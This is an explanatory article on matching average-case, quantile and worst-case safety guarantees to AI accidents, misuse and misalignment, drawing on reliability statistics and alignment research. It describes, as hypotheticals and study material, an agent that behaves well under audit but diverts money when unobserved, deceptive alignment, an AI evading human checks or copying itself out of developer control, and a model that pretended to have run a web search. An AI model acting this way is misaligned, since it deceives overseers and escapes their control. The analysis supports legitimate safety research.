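# Average-case and worst-case safety guarantees for AI accidents, misuse and misalignment

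## Average-case and worst-case claims about an AI system

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is about how often the system fails or how much harm it can do, and it takes one of two basic forms. An average-case estimate is the probability or expected harm of failure when situations come from a stated distribution, such as the questions customers ask a chatbot in an ordinary week. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that no situation in a stated set, however improbable, leads to unacceptable failure. Engineers have long used both. A bridge builder, for example, estimates how often the river will flood the approach road and promises that the deck will carry any lorry of up to forty tonnes.

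AI systems can fail in at least three ways. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the system aimed at or knew would follow. A nurse asks an assistant to convert a prescription, for instance, and the assistant gets the dose wrong. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses the system to cause, as when a burglar asks a chatbot for help with a break-in. Misalignment means that the system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. An AI agent that pays a company's invoices might behave perfectly while someone checks its work, and start diverting money once it comes across an account that nobody audits. (The grouping is close to that of Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, who speak of mistakes where this text has accidents.)

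### The average-case estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a compact definition. Let $M$ be a model that turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$. Let $C$ be a test that returns 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not, and let $D$ be a probability distribution over inputs. The quantity to estimate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,].$$

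When some failures are worse than others, a loss $L(x)$ that measures the harm from input $x$ replaces the pass-or-fail test, and the average-case quantity becomes the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)]$. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss equals the probability of failure.

Take a model that fails on one input in a million, so that $p = 10^{-6}$, and suppose that its users send a million queries a day, each an independent draw from $D$. The expected number of failures per day is $10^6 \times 10^{-6} = 1$. That does not mean one failure every day. The chance that all million queries pass is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6}$, which is very nearly $1/e$, or 37%. So the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. (Roughly 37% of days bring exactly one failure and 26% bring two or more.) Over a week the chance of at least one is 99.9%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025),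 in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the general formula for $n$ queries whose individual failure probabilities $p_i$ may differ:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

An AI system usually handles far more queries in deployment than in testing, so a test can miss rare failures that later occur in deployment. For example, a failure that occurs about once in a million queries has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a trial run of a thousand queries. Developers need other methods for failures this rare.

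The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but the expected count does not. Suppose people copy prompts from one another, so that the million daily queries are a thousand different prompts, each sent a thousand times. The expected number of failures is still one a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day falls to about 0.1%, and when a prompt does fail, it fails all thousand times it is sent that day.

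A failure rate is meaningful only relative to a stated distribution $D$. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models generate 20,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept each model fixed and changed only the distribution of artificial prompts. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 0.545 under one distribution and 0.0093 under another, nearly a sixtyfold difference. For Mistral 7B, the same change raised the estimate from 0.019 to 0.090. The researchers note that changing the distribution changes the quantity being measured, so a model has no single failure rate that better measurement could reveal. They also warn against treating any of these figures as a forecast for real use.

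A forecast for real use needs the natural distribution, which is the mix of situations that arise in ordinary use, not ones picked because the system fails in them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) approximate this distribution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. At OpenAI, they took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the failures. They still describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution", since how people use the model changes with the season, the news and the available tools.

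A stated distribution $D$ has to include the model's tools and surroundings as well as users' prompts. Their least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a quirk in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in production traffic was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and much less of it to any change in what users asked.

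### The worst-case guarantee

A worst-case guarantee replaces the distribution with a set $S$ of situations and bounds the harm in every one of them:

$$\sup_{x \in S} L(x) \le b.$$

The symbol sup stands for supremum, the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds. In a finite set, it is the largest loss. For a pass-or-fail test, the guarantee is that $C(M(x)) = 0$ for every $x$ in $S$, and one counterexample refutes it. For the one-in-a-million model, the guarantee is false if $S$ contains everything that users might send, but true if a filter removes the failing inputs and $S$ contains only what gets through.

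The meaning of a worst-case claim therefore depends on $S$ as much as the meaning of an average depends on $D$. For example, if the makers of a dose calculator have checked it for every drug on a list of two hundred and every adult weight from 40 to 150 kilograms, their guarantee is useful on an adult ward but does not cover children. If $S$ is not specified, "safe in the worst case" could refer to a single prompt or to every possible string of text.

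Research on image recognition shows how a published "worst case" can be narrower than it sounds. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the standard measure there, adversarial risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $x$ a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\ell$ the loss, and $\Delta$ a set of permitted small alterations, such as changes to the pixels. The supremum is over alterations, and the expectation outside it is over pictures. A low adversarial risk is therefore a worst-case result about alterations but an average-case result about pictures, so interpreting it requires knowing both $\Delta$ and the distribution of pictures.

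### Adding an opponent

An adversarial guarantee is a claim that holds against an opponent who searches for failures with stated access and resources. The statement of the opponent's goal, access, knowledge and budget is the threat model. One way to write the guarantee is that, for every opponent $A$ whom the threat model $T$ allows,

$$\Pr[\,A \text{ finds an } x \in S \text{ with } C(M(x)) = 1\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

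For a person who knows a failing input, the one-in-a-million model has a failure rate of 100%. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same numbers to explain that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it. An opponent who knows no failing input and can only draw a thousand queries from $D$ has about a 0.1% chance of success. The difference comes from the threat model, since the AI model is the same in both cases.

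Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, offer an analogy from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient can tell if noise has corrupted it. This works well against noise but is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code mixes a secret key into the computation, which protects against forgers under a threat model in which they lack the key.

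An adversarial guarantee can also hold where a worst-case guarantee fails, because a failing input may exist but be too hard to find. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that a standard cryptographic function produces by scrambling the text. Suppose one particular string counts as the failure. Its probability is easy to estimate, at one in $2^{256}$ if we treat the hash as random, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. So although a developer could not honestly promise that no such input exists, they could reasonably promise that no opponent with realistic computing power will find one.

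### From the worst case to the average, and not back

If the loss is at most $b$ in every situation in $S$, and $D$ generates only situations in $S$, then the expected loss under $D$ is also at most $b$, because an average of numbers cannot exceed their upper bound. This holds for every such distribution, including ones nobody has thought of.

The condition that $D$ stays inside $S$ is easy to overlook. Let a share $\eta$ of real situations fall outside $S$, and let $B$ be the greatest harm possible there. The bound on the average loosens to

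$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)] \le (1-\eta)\,b + \eta B.$$

If a pass-or-fail guarantee rules out every failure inside $S$ ($b = 0$, $B = 1$) but one query in a thousand falls outside $S$, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. That would be a thousand times the failure rate of the model in the running example, which has no worst-case guarantee.

A low average loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. In the running example, the average loss is one in a million and the worst-case loss is 1. Two models can also have the same average loss but very different worst cases. Suppose the first model always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest, while the second has some randomness in its answers, as language models usually do, and fails with probability one in a million on every input. Counting failures under random use would not distinguish them, because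 both have the same 63% chance of at least one failure in a million queries. They differ in their maximum elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues' term for the chance that a sampled answer to one fixed query shows the bad behaviour. The maximum is 1 for the first model and one in a million for the second. Someone who knows an input on which the first model fails needs only one try to cause a failure, whereas the second model has no especially weak input and takes about 700,000 tries for an even chance of one failure.

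In principle, a low enough average failure rate can rule out failure on every input. If $D$ is uniform over $N$ inputs and the model is deterministic, a failure rate below $1/N$ means that no input fails. But the small language models that Wu and Hilton tested have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than $10^{187}$ prompts of forty tokens, far too many for any sample to establish a rate that low.

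A system trained for the worst case will not necessarily do better in everyday use. Robey and colleagues review evidence that image classifiers trained against worst-case alterations lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is consistent with the implication, which guarantees only that a worst-case bound also holds on average. A system that never exceeds $b$ may be just under it on most inputs, while another that far exceeds $b$ on one input may be well below it on the rest.

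### Quantile measures between the two

Between the mean and the maximum lie measures that look at the bad tail of the loss distribution. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, bring two of them from finance to language models. Value at risk at level $\beta$ is the smallest loss that at least a share $\beta$ of outcomes do not exceed, in other words a percentile. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the tail beyond that percentile. So at the 90% level, to take the example in *Performative Risk Control* (2025), the first is the 90th percentile of losses and the second is the average of the worst 10%. If $Q(u)$ is the loss at percentile $u$, conditional value at risk is

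$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 Q(u)\,du.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 it rises towards the largest loss that $D$ can produce. The values below are for the one-in-a-million model, with a loss of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.000001 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 0.0001 |
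| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst one in a million | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 |

The percentile in the second row can be misleading because it ignores all outcomes beyond it, so for a rare failure it can be lower than the mean. Conditional value at risk is never lower than the mean, which makes it the better candidate for a measure between the average case and the worst case.

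Robey and colleagues approach from the other end and relax the supremum. They let a classifier ignore a share $\rho$ of the possible alterations to a picture and take the smallest bound $u^*(\rho)$ that covers the remainder. A stricter tolerance can only raise the bound, so for $\rho \ge \rho'$

$$u^*(\rho) \le u^*(\rho') \le u^*(0) \le t^*,$$

where $t^*$ is the true supremum. The last step deserves attention. Even with a tolerance of zero, $u^*(0)$ leaves out alterations to which the distribution gives no probability, and $t^*$ does not. An opponent is free to use those too.

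The more heavily people use a system, the further into the tail its evaluators need to look. Jones and colleagues match the 99th percentile to a hundred queries and the 99.99th to ten thousand; for a deployment of a million queries, evaluators need to consider the one-in-a-million query. Zollo and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants to be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's answers stay under a toxicity limit. The 95% covers the risk that the test sample was unrepresentative. At a million answers a day, that standard allows up to 75,000 daily answers over the limit.

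Like the average, all these measures depend on $D$. Zollo and colleagues' basic bounds require test data drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in deployment, although they extend some of the bounds to shifts in that distribution. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls conditional value at risk directly, but its guarantee applies only to exchangeable losses, roughly those whose order carries no information, so that past cases can stand in for future ones. A person who has found the failing input and sends it all day breaks that condition, because every percentile of the loss in that person's traffic is 1.

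## Why the right guarantee depends on who selects the situations

A person who keeps sending one failing input changes the failure rate without changing the model. This is the starting point for an argument that matches safety claims to risks according to who or what selects the situations. It has four premises:

1. A failure rate is valid only for the distribution on which someone measured it.
2. Accidents arise without regard to where the system fails.
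3. People who misuse a system, and systems that are misaligned, pick situations because of what happens there.
4. A bound over a set of situations holds no matter how anyone picks from the set.

If all four are true, a failure rate suits accidents, and a bound suits misuse and misalignment.

### The four premises

The first premise follows from the definition of a failure rate, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Let $p$ be the failure rate in ordinary use, and suppose that some process makes failing inputs $s$ times as common as they were. The new failure rate is

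$$p' = s\,p, \qquad 0 \le s \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

When users pay no attention to where the model fails, $s$ stays at about 1. Selection pressure is any process, human or machine, that raises $s$ by making failure-prone situations or actions more likely than they would be by chance. Selection can multiply the failure rate by at most ten if a model fails on one input in ten, but by up to a million if it fails on one in a million. So a lower failure rate in ordinary use can understate the failure rate under selection by a larger factor.

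The second premise is about the user's motive. A nurse types in an unusual prescription because the doctor wrote it, and would do so even if the assistant handled it perfectly. That keeps $s$ near 1, though not exactly 1. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4's browser quirk would occur was about 21 times too low even though nobody was selecting situations to trigger it, but a user who could trigger it at will would have produced a rate nearly 59,000 times the forecast.

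A failure rate can be hard to establish even when there is no opponent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI with aerospace, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody measures that rate directly (a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years), so the figure serves as a target for the safety argument. The paper finds that alignment research cannot work towards a similar number because it lacks base-rate data, systems whose behaviour stays stable over time, and a manageable list of ways to fail. Those gaps would also weaken an estimate of how often rare accidents happen.

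For misuse, the third premise is close to true by definition, since a burglar who asks a chatbot for help with a break-in wants the harmful answer. For misalignment, it is a substantive claim about how AI systems behave. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) defends this claim using the example of Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Quicksort is very slow on certain lists, but programmers use it anyway because those lists seldom come up. The paper argues that we can't rely on bad inputs being rare with highly capable AI, because it searches for inputs that serve its objective rather than sampling them at random.

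That argument seems incomplete, because a system that searches for whatever serves its objective will find failures only if failures serve that objective. The agent that pays a company's invoices must have a goal that diverted money would help it achieve, and it must be able to recognise an unaudited account. If both are true, the agent does not need to control which invoices arrive, because it can behave well until a suitable one arrives.

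The fourth premise holds for situations in the set $S$, by the reasoning in the previous section, but an opponent has good reason to choose situations outside it. Staff on an adult ward will seldom enter a child's weight into the dose calculator, but someone who wants a wrong dose can do so every time. A bound meant for opponents therefore has to cover every situation they can create.

A worst-case bound that covers ordinary use would also work for accidents, but establishing it usually takes more effort than accidents warrant. One could also try to use an average-case failure rate for misuse by assigning probabilities to attackers, which requires forecasting how many people will search for failures and how well.

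### Google DeepMind's grouping

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that each group contains risks that similar measures can address. In misuse the user is an adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary and happen mainly because the real world is complex. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

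Because mistakes involve no adversary, they infer that standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Their evidence is that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they grant that this is partly because they count only significant harm to humanity as severe. They also expect that wherever developers build defences against adversaries, those defences will be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. They see two settings in which a mistake could plausibly still cause severe harm. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without detecting the danger, and military rivals might deploy AI where the stakes are extreme because each fears falling behind.

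The inference is plausible, but even if standard safety engineering suffices, a failure rate may not, because engineers also use bounds. For example, Shah and colleagues' recommended measures against mistakes include a shield, which verifies that each action is safe before the AI carries it out. They cite an AI for cooling data centres that used a shield, among other measures, to keep the building within its safe operating range. In the two exceptional settings, even a single failure may be unacceptable, and nobody can learn the failure rate by observing failures. So the right guarantee depends on the size of the possible harm as well as on who selects the situations, and some accidents call for a bound even though nobody is searching for the situations that cause them.

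Their category of misalignment is also wider than the word "adversary" suggests. They treat an AI as knowing the reasons for its output if those reasons are present in the model or its training, even if the model cannot state them. A loan-assessment model that rejects too many applicants from minority groups therefore counts as misaligned. But such a model does not choose when to discriminate, and auditors can measure its bias on a sample of ordinary applications. The case that needs a bound is what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Whether a rate is appropriate depends on how the failures come about, not on whether they are called misalignment.

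### Reasons to assume the worst

People assume the worst about AI for several reasons, only some of which involve an opponent. Shlegeris (2021) separates these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because he thinks researchers often confuse them.

One reason is "being optimized against". Shlegeris expects that if ten clever people checked every action an unaligned AI proposed, the AI would still come up with something harmful that they missed. He therefore rejects the reassurance that only a small fraction of possible actions would be devastating. To change his mind, a critic would need to show that there is no adversarial selection (refuting the third premise), that no such actions exist (a worst-case guarantee), or that they are too hard for the adversary to find (an adversarial guarantee).

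A quite different reason is that most of the possibilities happen to be bad. Shlegeris's example is the claim, from Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to improve its training score, might take any of those paths, but it is not trying to produce a dangerous model. Shlegeris writes that if half of the policies it might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving. That would not follow if an opponent were choosing the policy.

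Both kinds of selection occur in the same story about misalignment, and it helps to write them separately. Let $q$ be the chance that training produces a misaligned model, and $r$ the chance that such a model, once deployed, finds a way to cause disaster. Then

$$\Pr[\text{disaster}] = q\,r.$$

If the developer closes ninety of a hundred gaps in its oversight, accidents that hit the gaps at random become 90% less likely to get through. But a misaligned model that can find any of the remaining ten is about as dangerous as before, so $r$ hardly changes. By contrast, improving the training method so that $q$ falls from 50% to 5% cuts the risk by 90%, even though misaligned models remain possible. Shlegeris admits that he confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote the post.

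The 50% figure applies to a single draw. If developers train ten models and each independently has a 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 9.6%. Training may also favour misaligned models without selecting for harm. Shah and colleagues note that a deceptive model can score better than an aligned one by exploiting flaws in the task specification. That would raise $q$, perhaps by a lot, but the risk would still depend on how common misaligned models are among those that training tends to find.

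Another reason to assume the worst case is that the resulting method works in more situations, an argument Shlegeris takes from cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, though they did not believe this was usually true. A method that works under that assumption works whether or not anyone is listening, while one that assumes privacy may fail. Alignment researchers sometimes make similar worst-case assumptions, for instance by designing a training method as though no tools existed for inspecting a model's internal workings.

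His remaining reasons have less to do with guarantees. One is that effort might do the most good in bad scenarios. If the chance $P$ of disaster follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the gap between the difficulty of alignment and the progress made, the benefit of a little extra progress is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is nearly certain should work on better ones.

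Unlikely problems can also be worth addressing when there are many of them. If a hundred independent problems each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 63% chance that at least one will occur. This reasoning uses ordinary probabilities, though it may sound like worst-case thinking. Shlegeris also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the more general point that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

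In a suggestion that Shlegeris includes, Mary Phuong divides the reasons into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the worlds in which they do. The matching argument depends on the first kind, specifically on being optimised against. A researcher who assumes an all-powerful adversary for the sake of generality has given no evidence that one exists.

### Events that mix the categories

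Real events do not always fit one category. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, distinguishes the categories by who wanted the bad outcome, and finds them less helpful in specific scenarios. In one that she considers likely, AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not care about. Nobody needs to have wanted the loss, and the AI may have worked as intended. Shah and colleagues accept that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. Shah and colleagues would then combine the measures for misuse with those for misalignment.

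The best reply applies the argument to each act of selection within an event. For example, a pharmacy's AI might misread a rare abbreviation and supply twice the prescribed amount of a drug. As long as the abbreviation appears only when doctors happen to write it, the pharmacy can estimate how often the error will occur. Suppose a patient then notices the error and starts adding the abbreviation to his prescriptions. The fault is the same, but the old estimate no longer covers him, so the pharmacy needs a bound that holds against people like him.

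Grace's scenario is harder to handle in this way. The people in it choose actions for benefits that come with harm to others, so there is selection pressure towards harm even though nobody wishes to do harm. A rate measured before people had the AI could therefore be badly wrong, and a guarantee that covers only harm to users would leave out the harm to others.

### Causes outside the system

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing AI risk into accident and misuse, mainly because people use the two words as though they covered everything. He thinks that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, like climate change, and comes from people who don't want to destroy anything but will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable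 and lets developers off too lightly, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm.

The structural perspective itself is older. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed that analysts also ask how a technology changes the environment people act in. For instance, it might create new trade-offs between safety and performance, or make a competition more winner-take-all.

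In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, lead author on DeepMind's paper, replied that people do assign blame for accidents with products, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if no one in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the structural framing people would just ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful. Steven Byrnes defended distinguishing an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers tend to assume the second case.

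The matching argument doesn't depend on who is to blame. A reckless company's product may still fail at random, and a failure rate may still describe how often. But structural causes give reason to doubt the second premise. Competition can lead a company to deploy a system in riskier settings than the ones it tested, or to publish only the tests that came out well. The reported failure rate would then be too low even if no user were trying to make the system fail.

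Some harms also fall outside any guarantee about a single system. Suppose a hundred banks each deploy an AI that sells shares when prices fall. Even if each AI did exactly what its developer intended, together they might turn a small fall in prices into a crash. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented, and exclude such risks from their scope. Krueger's criticism holds here, because sorting risks into accident, misuse and misalignment would leave these harms uncovered even if each category had the right guarantee.

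### Guarantees that may be impossible to give

Even if a bound is the right claim in theory, perhaps nobody can supply one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a comment on Shlegeris's post that most worst-case assumptions make the problem "entirely impossible". His example was work at Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organisation, on making language models robust to adversaries. He expected the techniques of the time to fail even against a fairly restricted adversary if the model had to stay accurate, though he thought the attempt was worthwhile for what it would teach. He was more optimistic that solutions with some empirical grounding would carry over to much more capable systems. He did not oppose every worst-case assumption, and had written his PhD thesis about them.

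How much this matters depends on which of Shlegeris's reasons applies. The cryptographer's reason is a choice of research strategy, and Shlegeris says he would defend such a pessimistic assumption only until he was convinced that it made his problem impossible. Being optimised against is different, because the opponent remains however difficult the defence is. Even if nobody can guarantee that a system will withstand an opponent, statistics on accidental failures are no substitute for that guarantee.

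Steinhardt's objection does support narrower guarantees, in which developers limit the set $S$, the opponent's budget or the harm they promise to prevent. One reply to him gave the example of prediction. Nobody can promise accurate predictions in the worst case, but it is sensible to aim for low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best strategy from a given set would have done in hindsight. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues against general guarantees, accepts that worst-case analysis does not rule out success in restricted settings. Restriction also reduces usefulness, and in the extreme case nobody would use a chatbot that avoided all harmful answers by refusing every request.

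### Matching claims to selectors

The table gives the claim that fits each source of failure, with the amendments that the objections call for.

| Source | Selector | Fitting claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Ordinary use, without regard to failures | Average-case estimate on the natural distribution, with a bound where one failure is too many | Use changes, and tests may miss rare failures |
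| Misuse | A person who wants the harmful result | Adversarial guarantee under a stated threat model | Real opponents may have more access or resources than the threat model allows |
| Misalignment | Training selects the model, which then selects when to act | Estimate of how often training goes wrong, with a bound on the harm if it does | A misaligned model may behave well in tests, and the bound must cover all that it can reach |

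## Random accidents: estimating failure rates from natural use

To estimate how often a system fails by accident, developers can run it on situations from ordinary use and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. If 30 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, the failure rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point. Severe failures are usually much rarer, so developers often see none in a test and have to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

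### The rule of three

Suppose a model answers $n$ independent queries without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, so the upper bound is the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

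$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about three billion for one in a billion. At one trial per second, the first test takes 50 minutes and the second takes 95 years.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a model that passed has a failure rate below $3/n$ need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

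If one of the 3,000 queries fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in a thousand, and the developer would need about 4,700 queries in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to one in a thousand. Repeating the test until the model passes doesn't solve this, because a model that fails once in a thousand queries has a 5% chance of passing a single 3,000-query test but a 51% chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts.

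Measuring a rate takes far more data than bounding it. To be 95% confident that an estimate is within 20% of the true rate, a developer needs to see about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ failures. For a model that fails once in a thousand queries, that means about 96,000 queries.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation ran into this problem decades ago because its target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a single critical system, one of many on board, would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

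In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to that standard in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

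One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but later bugs can take too long to appear. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough to meet the target, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

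Another shortcut is for separate teams to write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. No feasible test can confirm independence at the level aviation needs, because even if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely turn up none.

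The numbers look better for systems that people seldom use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. (Flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second.)

Littlewood and Strigini also look at what a clean run is worth to an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another $t$ hours without one is

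$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

So after 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of another billion clean hours must first observe a billion, unless they have other grounds for confidence. The developer's track record might provide some, but not much. If a development method has produced ten acceptable systems out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion of the method should put the chance that the eleventh is acceptable at 11/12, or 92%.

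Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. They reject some later writers' reading of the paper, that nobody could demonstrate a rate below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 uses. They add that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it had to act, while the one for the EPR, a newer reactor type then proposed for the UK, needed one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how difficult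 it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

A system can have a low failure rate even if no one can demonstrate it. Aviation, at least, has had a better record than Butler and Finelli predicted when they wrote that, without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements, even though the checks consist mainly of code review, automated analysis and ordinary testing. But engineers wrote that software to a specification and can inspect it line by line, so its record offers less reassurance about a system whose behaviour comes from training.

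*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Road tests can bound the rate of common accidents much sooner than the rate of deaths. For reported crashes, which occurred at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, the same test would take about 1.6 million crash-free miles.

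### Importance sampling for language models

Language models are much easier to test than cars. A developer can run thousands of queries in parallel, and nobody dies if a test answer is wrong. But as Jones and colleagues point out, deployed models process billions of queries a day, so a developer who relied on counting failures would need billions of test answers and a way to judge each one.

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer samples. It involves sampling from a different distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query, with samples taken from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. Wu and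 Hilton study a complementary problem, in which the inputs vary according to a formal distribution and the model's answer to each input is fixed.

Let $\pi(o \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives output $o$ to query $x$, and $g(o \mid x)$ the probability that the altered copy does. Let $C(o)$ be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The chance of a harmful answer from the original is

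$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim g}\left[\frac{\pi(o \mid x)}{g(o \mid x)}\, C(o)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x)}{g(o_i \mid x)}\, C(o_i),$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are $k$ answers from the altered copy. The fraction inside the sum is the correction, which gives little weight to an answer that the copy produces much more often than the original would.

For example, suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original gives it with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.5. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the original's true probability. Sampling 500 answers from the original instead would have only about a 5% chance of producing a harmful one.

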